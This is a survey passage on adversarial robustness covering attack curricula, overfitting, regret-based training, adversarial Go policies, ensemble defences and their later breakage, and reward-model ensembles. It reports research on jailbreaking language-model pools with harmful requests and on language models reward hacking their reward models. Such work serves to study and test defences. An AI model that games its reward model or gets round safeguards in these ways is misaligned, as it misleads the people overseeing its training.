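*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the attack to the current model. Its method, friendly adversarial training, runs PGD until the model misclassifies the image, takes zero to three more steps, and trains on the result. Early in training, one or two steps may be enough to cause a misclassification. Later the attack needs more, so the difficulty rises without a planned schedule.

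Friendly training stops the attack early to avoid altered images that lie deep among those of another class. In a test with two classes of CIFAR-10, full PGD left the classes heavily mixed in one of the network's later layers, while the shortened attack kept them mostly apart. On one network, friendly training also kept working at training radii above about 0.06, roughly twice the usual 8/255, where plain adversarial training broke down.

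These are the published results for large networks on CIFAR-10, all tested at 8/255. The C&W attack here uses 30 steps of PGD to optimise the margin.

| Training | Clean | Single step | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.30 | 56.10 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| Curriculum (Cai) | 77.43 | 57.17 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| Dynamic (Wang) | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 |
| Friendly, training radius 8/255 | 89.34 | 65.52 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
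| Friendly, training radius 16/255 | 87.00 | 65.94 | 49.86 | 48.65 |

The figures for Cai's curriculum come from Wang and colleagues, who describe the method only as a gradual increase in PGD steps, so their version may have left out the rounding. The curriculum scored 4.5 points lower than plain adversarial training under C&W. Dynamic and friendly training gained 7 to 10 points under the single-step attack but only 0 to 2 points under C&W.

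### What AutoAttack left of the gains

Small differences in results between papers mean little here, because the training settings also differed. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings of about twenty methods and found hardly any two alike. Cai's curriculum, for instance, used five times the weight decay of dynamic training. A slight change in weight decay could by itself lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, more than most of the gains in the table.

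Pang and colleagues therefore changed one setting at a time. Stopping the attack early, with a few more extra steps allowed as training went on, raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to about 86%. Accuracy under 10-step PGD hardly moved, from 53.58% to about 53%, but under AutoAttack it fell from 48.51% to between 45.96% and 46.60%. The method had traded some robustness for clean accuracy, a loss that PGD accuracy mostly failed to reflect. Letting the perturbation radius grow from zero over the first 10 to 20 epochs changed almost nothing, with accuracy of 48.17% to 48.48% under AutoAttack. These figures are for a small network on one dataset, but they isolate the effect of the schedule better than the original comparisons do.

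*Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) lists AutoAttack scores for many methods, but none for Cai's curriculum or dynamic training. It gives friendly training 53.51% under AutoAttack and 49.86% under 20-step PGD. AutoAttack is much the stronger test, and a single model would hardly do better under it, so the 53.51% almost certainly belongs to a different model, probably the version of friendly training that builds on TRADES. TRADES without the friendly attack has 53.08% in the same table.

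Their own curriculum varies pixels instead of attack steps. It first trains the network to rely on the same parts of the image as a teacher network, then narrows the set of pixels that should be able to change the answer from the top 90% to the top 50% by importance. The model kept 59.59% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 54.71% under AutoAttack after 10–20% of the usual training time, which is a good result for so little training. But the threat model still allows the attacker to change every pixel, and training only discourages the network from responding to pixels outside the selected set.

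### Why the order of training proves nothing about the result

In the last 20 epochs of dynamic training, the threshold is zero and the objective is the same as in plain adversarial training. The earlier epochs affect only where this final stage starts, and so which of the many valleys in the loss it ends up in. This can change accuracy a great deal, but any guarantee that follows from the final loss would apply equally to a model that reached the same loss without a schedule.

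Wang and colleagues do offer a theorem about the path. Write $L_S$ for the robust loss on the training set and $\delta$ for the largest convergence score that the attack leaves. After $T$ training steps,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla L_S(\theta^t)\rVert_2^2\ \le\ 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\delta}{\mu}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradients, $\Delta$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, $L$ and $L_{\theta x}$ bound how fast the gradients change, and $\mu$ describes how sharply the loss curves down around its peak. The first term shrinks towards zero with more training, and the second does too with a better attack, so the average slope of the training loss becomes small.

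A very bad model can have a small slope. A network whose weights are all zero gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% for every image. On a training set with equal numbers of each class, the slope of the loss is exactly zero, but the network is wrong on nine images out of ten. In addition, $L_S$ covers only the training images.

The theorem also assumes that the loss is strongly concave within each perturbation set, which means that it curves downwards everywhere. Networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind, are linear in pieces, and the cross-entropy loss of a linear function never curves downwards, so the assumption fails on every piece.

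Zhang and colleagues come closer to a guarantee by proving an upper bound on the share of inputs that an attacker can break. The bound is the ordinary loss plus a second term. If the perturbation set contains any misclassified version of the input, this term uses the one with the lowest loss. Otherwise, it uses the correctly classified version with the highest loss. The bound is valid, but evaluating it requires knowing whether a misclassified version exists, which is what the attack was meant to determine. Certified training also often enlarges the perturbation radius gradually, but its proof of robustness comes from a bound on the finished network.

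### Two ways to overfit to an attack

In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training data and worse on new data. Adversarial training adds two more forms, and a training schedule that ends at the wrong point can lead to either.

In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images while it falls on test images. Cai and colleagues saw this with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on attacked test images peaked at around 45% and then declined. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, found that it appears as networks get larger. A narrow network didn't overfit this way, but one with the same depth and seven times the width did.

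The simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak, as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) recommended in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. In Croce and Hein's tests, the model Rice and colleagues released kept 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model. Pang and colleagues note that early stopping alone matches the gains from almost all the improvements proposed by then. The trainer still has to choose the stopping point by attacking held-out images, so the quality of the choice depends on the quality of that attack.

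Yu and colleagues trace the problem to a fixed perturbation radius. As the network becomes more robust, the same radius gives weaker and weaker attacks, and the network uses its capacity on them at the expense of stronger ones. Their method, also a curriculum, enlarges the radius for each image until the loss reaches a chosen level or the radius reaches a set maximum, so attacks can stay strong for longer as the network becomes more robust. They also warn that many claims to have improved accuracy without losing robustness are based on tests with PGD, and that stronger attacks have defeated some of these networks.

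Catastrophic overfitting is faster and more severe. It affects training with single-step attacks, which researchers use because each extra step requires another pass through the network. Such training can work well. A model from Wong, Rice and Kolter's *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020) kept 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than a point below Mądry and colleagues' model. But during training, a model may suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks while its accuracy under the single-step attack stays high.

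This can happen when the loss rises and then falls along the direction of attack. Suppose it is 0.1 at the original image, 3 halfway to the edge of the perturbation set and 0.1 at the edge. A single-step attack jumps to the edge and misses the error in the middle, while an attack that takes two half-sized steps finds it. Training that uses only the point at the edge doesn't directly penalise the high loss in the middle and may even increase it. Training with more steps doesn't entirely prevent this. In one of Cai and colleagues' runs of plain adversarial training on SVHN, the model had 88% accuracy under the 10-step attack used in training, 9% under 50 steps and 5% under 100.

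Lin's thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), brings together several remedies that he and his colleagues first published in 2023 and 2024. In one experiment with a radius of 16/255, a model trained with a single-step attack collapsed in the ninth epoch. Lin links the collapse to what he calls abnormal adversarial examples, altered images that fail to mislead the model even though the attack was meant to raise its loss. Training on them distorts the boundary between classes, which produces more of them. A penalty that suppresses them prevented the collapse in his experiments.

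His second explanation is that shortcuts inside the network produce the right answer on single-step attacks without real robustness. Small changes to the weights during training disrupt these shortcuts. He also argues that in ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting, the network tends to memorise particular training patterns too strongly. These remedies make low-compute training much more dependable, but researchers still measure their success by a score under attacks.

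### Curricula of environments

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, and a designer can often generate the situations it learns in, most basically through domain randomisation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained an object detector on simulated scenes with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. OpenAI (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, made this a curriculum by widening the range of simulated conditions whenever the agent did well. The physical hand solved the cube in about 60% of attempts, but in only about 20% when the cube was scrambled as hard as possible.

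Domain randomisation raises the average reward over the generated environments, so a rare environment has little influence on what the agent learns. A designer could instead look for the environments where the agent does worst. The trouble is that the worst environment is usually an impossible one, such as a maze with no path to the goal, and the agent learns nothing from it. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed looking for high regret. For a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions), an environment $e$ and an expected reward $U$,

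$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,e)=\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',e)-U(\pi,e)$$

In an impossible maze, neither the agent nor the best policy earns any reward, so the regret is zero. If the agent fails a maze that the best policy solves for a reward of 1, the regret is 1.

Their method, PAIRED, trains three models together. One designs environments, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The designer and the antagonist earn the difference between the antagonist's reward and the protagonist's, and the protagonist tries to reduce that difference. Dennis and colleagues proved that at an equilibrium, where neither the protagonist alone nor the other two together can do better by changing, the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret. If some policy stays within 0.1 of the best possible reward in every environment, so does the protagonist. The guarantee covers the environments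 that the designer can build.

But no theorem shows that training reaches the equilibrium. Three networks that learn at once can cycle through strategies without settling, as players of rock, paper, scissors do when each counters the other's last move. The true regret can't generally be computed either, because the best possible reward in an environment is usually unknown. PAIRED uses the antagonist's reward instead of the best possible one, so a solvable maze that defeats both agents appears to have no regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that the substitutes for regret in later methods of this kind track the agent's success rate instead of its regret, so much of the training went to environments the agent had already mastered.

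Even so, the regret objective has an advantage when the cases that matter are rare in training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. Suppose a simulated mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the same corner in 999 of 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner gets 99.9% of the highest possible average reward. Training that stops within 0.1% of the best average may therefore leave the mouse with this behaviour, although its regret in the last maze is the largest possible.

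In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) made this argument precise by proving that approximately maximising average reward can leave such a policy in place, while approximately minimising worst-case regret rules it out. In their experiments with small grid worlds, domain randomisation produced the misdirected behaviour, and regret-based methods were more robust to it. Those methods did not find a minimax-regret policy in every case, so the theorem did not apply to all the trained agents.

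### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go is the clearest example of the gap between trained play and equilibrium play. KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself, so its opponents grew stronger as it did. A program playing at equilibrium would win at least half its games on average against any opponent, provided it played both colours equally often.

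Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained a second program only to beat it. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, and it trained against a series of increasingly strong versions. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well by ordinary standards. Its main strategy is to lead KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small living group, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo fails to detect the danger until it is too late. The strategy also worked against other strong programs, and human experts could learn to use it without a computer's help.

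Go is a favourable setting for a defence because its rules fix exactly what an opponent may do. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the training that KataGo's developers had given it on hand-built positions containing the ring. The second was iterated adversarial training, in which the researchers repeatedly trained an attacker against the current program and then trained the program against that attacker. The third was a program they trained with a different network architecture.

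Some of the defended programs learned to handle the attacks used in their training. But no defended program held up against a new attacker trained specifically to beat it, and the new attackers won most of their games. Most of the reliable strategies were variants of the ring attack, even against programs that had trained heavily on it.

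## Does combining several models make them harder to fool?

The ring attack worked against several strong Go programs, although the attacker had trained against only one of them. But ensembles depend on models usually failing on different inputs, so that the ones that are right can outvote the ones that are wrong.

Suppose that five image classifiers each misclassify 20% of inputs and that the ensemble gives the majority's answer. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three models err on the same input is

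$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2+5(0.2)^4(0.8)+(0.2)^5\approx 0.058$$

If five models each err on 20% of inputs and their errors are independent, majority voting cuts the error rate to about 5.8%, and 25 such models would bring it down to about 0.04%. If the models all err on the same inputs, the majority is wrong on 20% of inputs however many models vote. In a case between these two, all five models err together on 15% of inputs, and err independently on the rest just often enough to bring each model's error rate to 20%. The majority then errs on 15.2% of inputs, and adding more such models can't lower that below 15%.

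*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies models that fit the data about equally well. It proves that if their failures on a given adversarial input are independent, the chance that a majority vote fails falls exponentially with the number of models. A similar bound holds when the failures are weakly correlated. But an attacker with full access can search for an input that defeats the vote. Suppose that every altered version of an image has an independent 20% chance of fooling each of five models. Any one version then has a 5.8% chance of fooling the majority, but an attacker who tries 100 versions has a 99.7% chance of finding one that does. A perturbation set contains far more than 100 versions, so under independence one that defeats the vote almost certainly exists. Stopping this attacker requires that no version in the set fool a majority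 of the models, which is a much stronger condition than independence.

### Why one change fools many models

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a change designed to fool one model also fools others. Black-box attackers use this by training their own model, attacking it and sending the results to their target. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adopts the explanation, proposed a year earlier by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, that image collections contain patterns that help predict the label but that people don't notice and a small change can reverse. Models trained on the same collection tend to rely on the same patterns, so reversing them misleads all the models at once.

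Models can also inherit weaknesses from a common teacher. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) counted how many distinct attacks it takes to break every model in a pool. On MNIST, a pool of different architectures took clearly more attacks than pools that varied only the starting weights or the training settings. In a pool of eight language models from five developers, getting every model to answer a harmful request took 5.4 distinct attacks on average. After the models had trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the average fell to 4.1, and after further training on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6, to 3.8. In a less varied pool of six models, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. The search may use more attacks than necessary, so the true numbers could be lower. An ensemble of models with a common teacher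 may therefore offer less variety than its size suggests.

### How much distance diversity can add

Linear models show exactly what diversity is worth. Let $M$ models each have a margin of $m$ on an input, and let the margin of model $i$ change with an alteration $\delta$ as

$$f_i(x+\delta)=m+w_i\cdot\delta,\qquad \lVert w_i\rVert_2=1$$

An attacker must move the input by an ℓ2 distance of $m$ to break any one model. If the ensemble averages the margins, its own margin is $m+\bar w\cdot\delta$, where $\bar w$ is the average of the gradients $w_i$. The shortest successful change runs directly against $\bar w$ and has length $m/\lVert\bar w\rVert_2$, where

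$$\lVert\bar w\rVert_2^2=\frac1{M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}w_i\cdot w_j$$

When the gradients are parallel, all $M^2$ products equal 1, so $\bar w$ has length 1 and the ensemble is no harder to break than a single model. When the gradients are orthogonal, only the $M$ products of a gradient with itself are nonzero, so $\bar w$ has length $1/\sqrt M$ and the attacker must move a distance of $m\sqrt M$. With nine models, that is three times the distance needed for a single model.

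Partial similarity limits the gain. If every pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of $c$, the distance is

$$m\sqrt{\frac{M}{1+(M-1)c}}$$

With $c=0.25$, nine models multiply the distance by 1.73, and no number of models can double it.

The gain also depends on how the ensemble combines its models' outputs. Under a majority vote, the attacker needs to fool only three of five models, which takes a distance of $m\sqrt3$ when the gradients are orthogonal, compared with $m\sqrt5$ for averaging. Under an ℓ∞ threat model, orthogonal gradients may not help. Models that rely on separate groups of pixels have orthogonal gradients, but an attacker who may change every pixel by $\varepsilon$ can attack all the groups at full strength at once. Diversity helps here only if the models respond to the same pixels in opposite directions.

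These distances are guarantees for linear models but not for deep networks, whose gradients can be orthogonal to each other at one image and nearly parallel a short distance away. An ensemble of deep networks therefore needs a separate proof, such as the certificates that *CEAR* (2026) builds into its ensembles.

### Training models to differ

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, proposed a penalty called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). ADP encourages the models to differ on the incorrect classes, since they should all agree on the correct one. It lists each model's probabilities for the incorrect classes, scales each list to length 1 and rewards the volume that the lists span. For two models, this is the area of a parallelogram, which is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when no class has a nonzero probability in both.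 ADP also rewards a less confident combined prediction. The hope is that a change to the input that pushes one model towards "dog" will push another towards "ship", so that the correct class still wins.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, introduced a gradient alignment loss (GAL) that directly penalises models whose loss gradients point in similar directions. This approach follows from the linear case.

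DVERGE separates the weaknesses themselves. Its training works roughly like this:

1. Take two training images, say a frog and a truck.
2. Alter the truck slightly until a hidden layer of model A responds to it as it does to the frog. To a person the image is still a truck, but model A tends to classify it as a frog.
3. Train the other models to classify the altered image as a truck.
4. Do the same for every other model's weaknesses.

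Yang and colleagues then measured transfer within ensembles of three small networks on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.03, or about 8/255. With ADP, 60% to 70% of the attacks that broke one network also broke another. With GAL, more than 80% transferred between two of the three networks. With DVERGE, only 3% to 6% transferred.

This is a large improvement against an attacker who can't see the ensemble. Yang and colleagues tested that case strictly, counting an image as correct only if the ensemble correctly classified all 30 altered versions made using other models, and DVERGE did best there too. But they acknowledge that its robustness to white-box attacks remains quite low, since each network keeps its weaknesses. Adding adversarial training helped, but the combination resisted large white-box perturbations worse than adversarial training alone. They attribute this to the networks' limited capacity,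 since capacity used to learn diverse fragile patterns isn't available for robust ones.

*TRS* (2021) gives a theoretical reason why different gradients aren't enough. Take an attack that makes one model choose a particular wrong class. The chance that it does the same to a second model is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

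Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the two models' average losses on clean inputs, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model gives the attacker's chosen class before the attack. $B$ is the greatest length of the models' gradients, $S$ is the greatest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients at any input, and $\beta$ is the fastest rate at which the gradients can change. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive.

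Making the gradients orthogonal ($S=0$) instead of identical ($S=1$) only reduces the factor after $\varepsilon B$ from 2 to 1.71. Suppose the two average losses add up to 0.1, $\ell_{\min}$ is 5 and $\varepsilon B$ is 2. If the models' gradients never change, the bound is 10% with identical gradients and 6.3% with orthogonal ones. If the gradients change fast enough for $\beta\varepsilon^2$ to reach 2, the denominator is negative in both cases and there is no bound.

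The TRS method therefore penalises similar gradients and also long ones, using PGD to look for the longest gradient near each training image. Its designers compared it with the other ensembles on CIFAR-10, with these accuracies in per cent under PGD with 50 steps:

| Ensemble | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| GAL | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| DVERGE | 37.1 | 10.5 |
| Penalty on similar gradients only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
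| The same, plus a penalty on gradient length at each image | 15.7 | 0.5 |
| TRS | 50.5 | 15.1 |

The ensemble trained only for different gradients had no robustness. TRS did much better at the small radius, but its accuracy was only 15.1% at 0.02, while Mądry and colleagues' single network kept 45.8% under PGD at the larger radius of 0.031. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ. The bound doesn't turn these scores into a guarantee, because it requires limits on $S$ and $\beta$ over all inputs, which a search near the training images can't establish. It also covers attacks on one member, not on the whole ensemble.

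*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports in its third chapter that making an ensemble's models smoother, by lowering their Lipschitz constants, made each one more robust but also made them more alike, so more attacks transferred between them. This is compatible with the TRS analysis, in which smoothness prevents transfer only if the models' gradients also differ. A designer therefore has to pursue smoothness and diversity together, even though they conflict.

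### What later tests left of the claims

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combined defences against an attacker who knew how the defences worked. The designers of two of these had tested them with attacks that ignored the defence, and He and colleagues put the third together themselves.

One defence, feature squeezing, compares a model's predictions on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and rejects the image if they differ too much. On MNIST, an attacker had to change an image by an average ℓ2 distance of 1.38 to fool the undefended model, 3.86 to defeat colour reduction alone and 4.76 to defeat the full combination. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.21, 0.95 and 0.60, so the full combination was easier to defeat than colour reduction alone. An ensemble of classifiers that specialised in different groups of classes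 raised the required change on MNIST by 81%, to 2.50.

The third test combined three detectors of adversarial examples that different teams had designed. The combination raised the change an attacker needed to make to CIFAR-10 images from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still imperceptible and little more than the strongest detector required alone. Transfer again explains much of the result, because examples designed to evade one of the other two detectors also evaded the weakest one in 92% to 96% of cases.

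Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested three ensembles published at leading conferences. For one of them, ADP, the original paper reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.01, and the re-test reduced this to 0%. The original gradient attacks had taken only ten steps, too few to converge. With enough steps, the same kind of attack already reduced accuracy to 10%. The published figures showed signs of this problem. At a radius of 0.02, ADP scored higher than an adversarially trained network, 30.4% to 27.8%, without training on attacked images. The original evaluation included many attacks, but several were closely related, so they failed together.

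Error-correcting output codes, which Verma and Swami proposed for this purpose in 2019, give each class a codeword of zeros and ones. Each model learns to predict one digit, and the ensemble chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted digits. If any two codewords differ in at least five places, the ensemble can tolerate two wrong digits. Because each model learns a different task, attacks should transfer less between them. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to under 5%. The last steps of the original calculation were numerically unstable, which spoiled the gradients that the original attacks relied on. The paper's reported accuracy of nearly 40% at a radius of 0.5 was also a warning sign, because an attacker can turn every image the same grey at that radius.

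EMPIR (Sen, Ravindran and Raghunathan, 2020) takes a majority vote among one ordinary network and two whose weights and activations have only a few bits of precision. The original evaluation used standard gradient attacks but none designed for the ensemble. A simple attack on the average of the three models' probabilities later reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation size of 0.031, even though it did not target the vote directly.

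Such defences remain weak even when the model's parameters are hidden. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested nine defences, including ADP and output codes, against an attacker who trains a copy of the defended model from its answers. Seven improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network.

### "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" and a corrected attack

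A more recent design combines several views within one network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, feed the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and take predictions from several of its internal layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions while limiting the influence of any single layer or class. They reported high accuracy under AutoAttack without adversarial training. They also reported that the model's gradients were meaningful to people, as those of robust models often are. For example, when they started from a blank image and maximised the score for "cat", cat-like features appeared.

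In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence's model with the published code. It classified 88.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 61.8% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Their adaptive attacks reduced the 61.8% to 10.9%, and the corresponding CIFAR-100 figure from 47.9% to 13.6%. They used 100 test images for each dataset, so the figures could be off by several points.

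The original evaluation was flawed because both the random noise and CrossMax masked the gradients. A check available at the time would have revealed this. The tester changes the model's last layer so that every input has a known error nearby, then runs the attack. The original attack found the planted error for only 60% of inputs. The meaningful gradients were not evidence against masking, because a model can have them and still have little robustness.

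The first version of the re-test also contained an error. Each stage of the attack measured the permitted change from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. The figures above come from the corrected version, which also includes attacks that a second team had developed separately. An altered image that fools a model must lie inside the perturbation set to prove that the model is not robust. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

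### The case for many weak defences

He and colleagues had combined two or three components, which some researchers thought was too few. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) claimed the opposite of He and colleagues in their title, *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses Can Be Strong*. They trained one model for each of 72 image transformations, such as rotation, blurring and compression, and reported that the ensemble withstood attackers who knew its models and its voting rule.

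In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) compared ensembles of models trained on reversible transformations, such as flips and rotations, with ensembles trained on transformations that destroy information, such as compression. With reversible transformations, PGD attacks on one model transferred to others 59.7% of the time on average, and attacking a single model cut the ensemble's accuracy to 32.6%. Ensembles using irreversible transformations kept about 50% accuracy whatever the voting rule, and adding more models hardly changed this, so the limited gain came from the lost information, not from the voting. Liao and colleagues attacked these ensembles only by transfer, because an attack can't easily pass its changes back through an irreversible step. A more direct attack might lower the 50%.

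The idea is still in use. *AdROD* (2026) generates a varied set of object detectors for self-driving cars and transforms the input differently for each one. In its designers' tests, the attack success rate was 26.3 percentage points lower with these transformations than with varied weights alone. Like the original tests of the earlier defences, these tests measured the ensemble against attacks its designers chose.

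### Choosing a model at random

An ensemble can also pick one of its models at random for each input, which takes no more compute than running a single model. *Randomization Matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treated attack and defence as a game and proved that, under mild conditions on the data, for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one outperforms it. The mixture it proposed did considerably better than adversarial training in its experiments. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) argued in reply that the usual test, a version of PGD adapted to the mixture, can miss errors. Under an attack designed for this case, the randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than single adversarially trained models.

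The theorem and the re-test are compatible, as a mixture of two equally likely models shows. On some inputs, the attacker can fool either model, but no single change fools both. For these inputs, the attacker has to guess which model will answer and succeeds half the time. If $s$ is the share of such inputs, the mixture's error rate is the average of the two models' error rates minus $s/2$. If the models err on 50% and 52% of attacked inputs and $s$ is 10%, the mixture errs on 46%. If they err on 50% and 70% and $s$ is still 10%, the mixture errs on 55%, so the better model alone would be safer. Mixing helps only when $s$ is larger than the gap between the models' error rates.

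In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out in general when randomised ensembles are useful, and used the results to design a training method whose models held up better against strong attacks. Even a successful mixture gives little protection to the inputs that make up $s$, because an attacker who can submit the same image several times will soon reach the model the image was designed to fool.

### Ensembles of reward models

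The attacker can also be a training process. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Training searches for answers with high predicted ratings and may find some that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models might prevent this if the models overrate different answers.

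Suppose five reward models give one answer the scores 9, 8, 9, 3 and 8, and another answer 7, 7, 6, 7 and 7. The first has the higher average, 7.4 against 6.8, but one model scores it far lower than the others do. A cautious rule uses the lowest score, so the second answer wins by 6 to 3. A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of one half, the second answer still wins, by 6.7 to 4.9.

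Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both cautious rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. When the language model generated many answers and the ensemble picked the best, the rules practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved results by up to 70%. Under reinforcement learning, the rules always reduced overoptimisation, and they prevented it when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

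Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more guarded conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They found that reward models that performed alike on familiar data could disagree widely on the answers that training produced, so combining them helped. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in the last stage of training. But some reward hacking remained in every ensemble because all the members made the same mistakes, such as overrating answers in the form of lists.

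Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation these ensembles need. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the weights of several reward models into one network, which takes no more computation to run than a single reward model. The language model trained with it won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave the reward models a common network with separate output layers, and found that this performed about as well as a full ensemble. Both methods need members that have much in common, and Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison of pretraining runs suggests that such members share more of their errors. If all five reward models overrate lists, for example, even the lowest of their scores is too high.

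## How well have claims of robustness survived stronger attacks?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences, including ADP, output codes and EMPIR, and found all of them much weaker than their designers had reported. Researchers had been re-testing published defences in this way since 2017.

### The re-tests of 2017 to 2020

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten proposed detectors of adversarial examples and bypassed them all by writing new loss functions aimed at the detectors. At that time, almost no designer tested a defence with an adaptive attack.

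A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the new defences at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Nine of these were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of them completely and the seventh partly, under their original threat models. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

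Designers responded by testing more carefully. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that about a third of defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, so their own sample was a harder target than earlier ones. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and published results for all of them. Their attacks cut the accuracy of every defence, in most cases to that of a baseline model. When sent the results, the designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. The attacks needed no new techniques, so better testing with existing tools could have exposed the weaknesses earlier.

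These samples were not random, so they can't show what share of all defences would fail. AutoAttack can be run on many more defences because it needs no tailoring. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it found lower accuracy than reported. The gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models, or about a quarter. (Talluri overstates this by writing that gaps of this size appeared "in most cases".) Many published figures were therefore somewhat too high, and a substantial minority were badly wrong.

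### Why the original tests missed the errors

Some tests failed because the attack couldn't get a useful gradient through part of the defence. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 17, which leaves 16 levels. Values of 105 and 106 both become 102, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can run the model with the rounding in place but compute the gradient as if it weren't there. If this gradient points towards a brighter value, the attack moves from 105 to 111, which rounds to 119. That is a change of 6, within a radius of 8. Athalye and colleagues named this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

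Random defences need a different remedy. If the model draws a random setting $r$ for each input, a single gradient reflects only that draw, so the attacker averages over $n$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Other tests used a loss that was a poor guide to errors. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Cross-entropy is not quite consistent. If an altered image gives the correct class a probability of 40% and a rival 50%, the model is wrong and the loss is 0.92. If another gives the correct class 30% and each of the nine other classes about 8%, the model is right but the loss is higher, at 1.20. A perfect search for the highest loss would return the second image and miss the error. An attack that minimises the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival avoids this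 problem.

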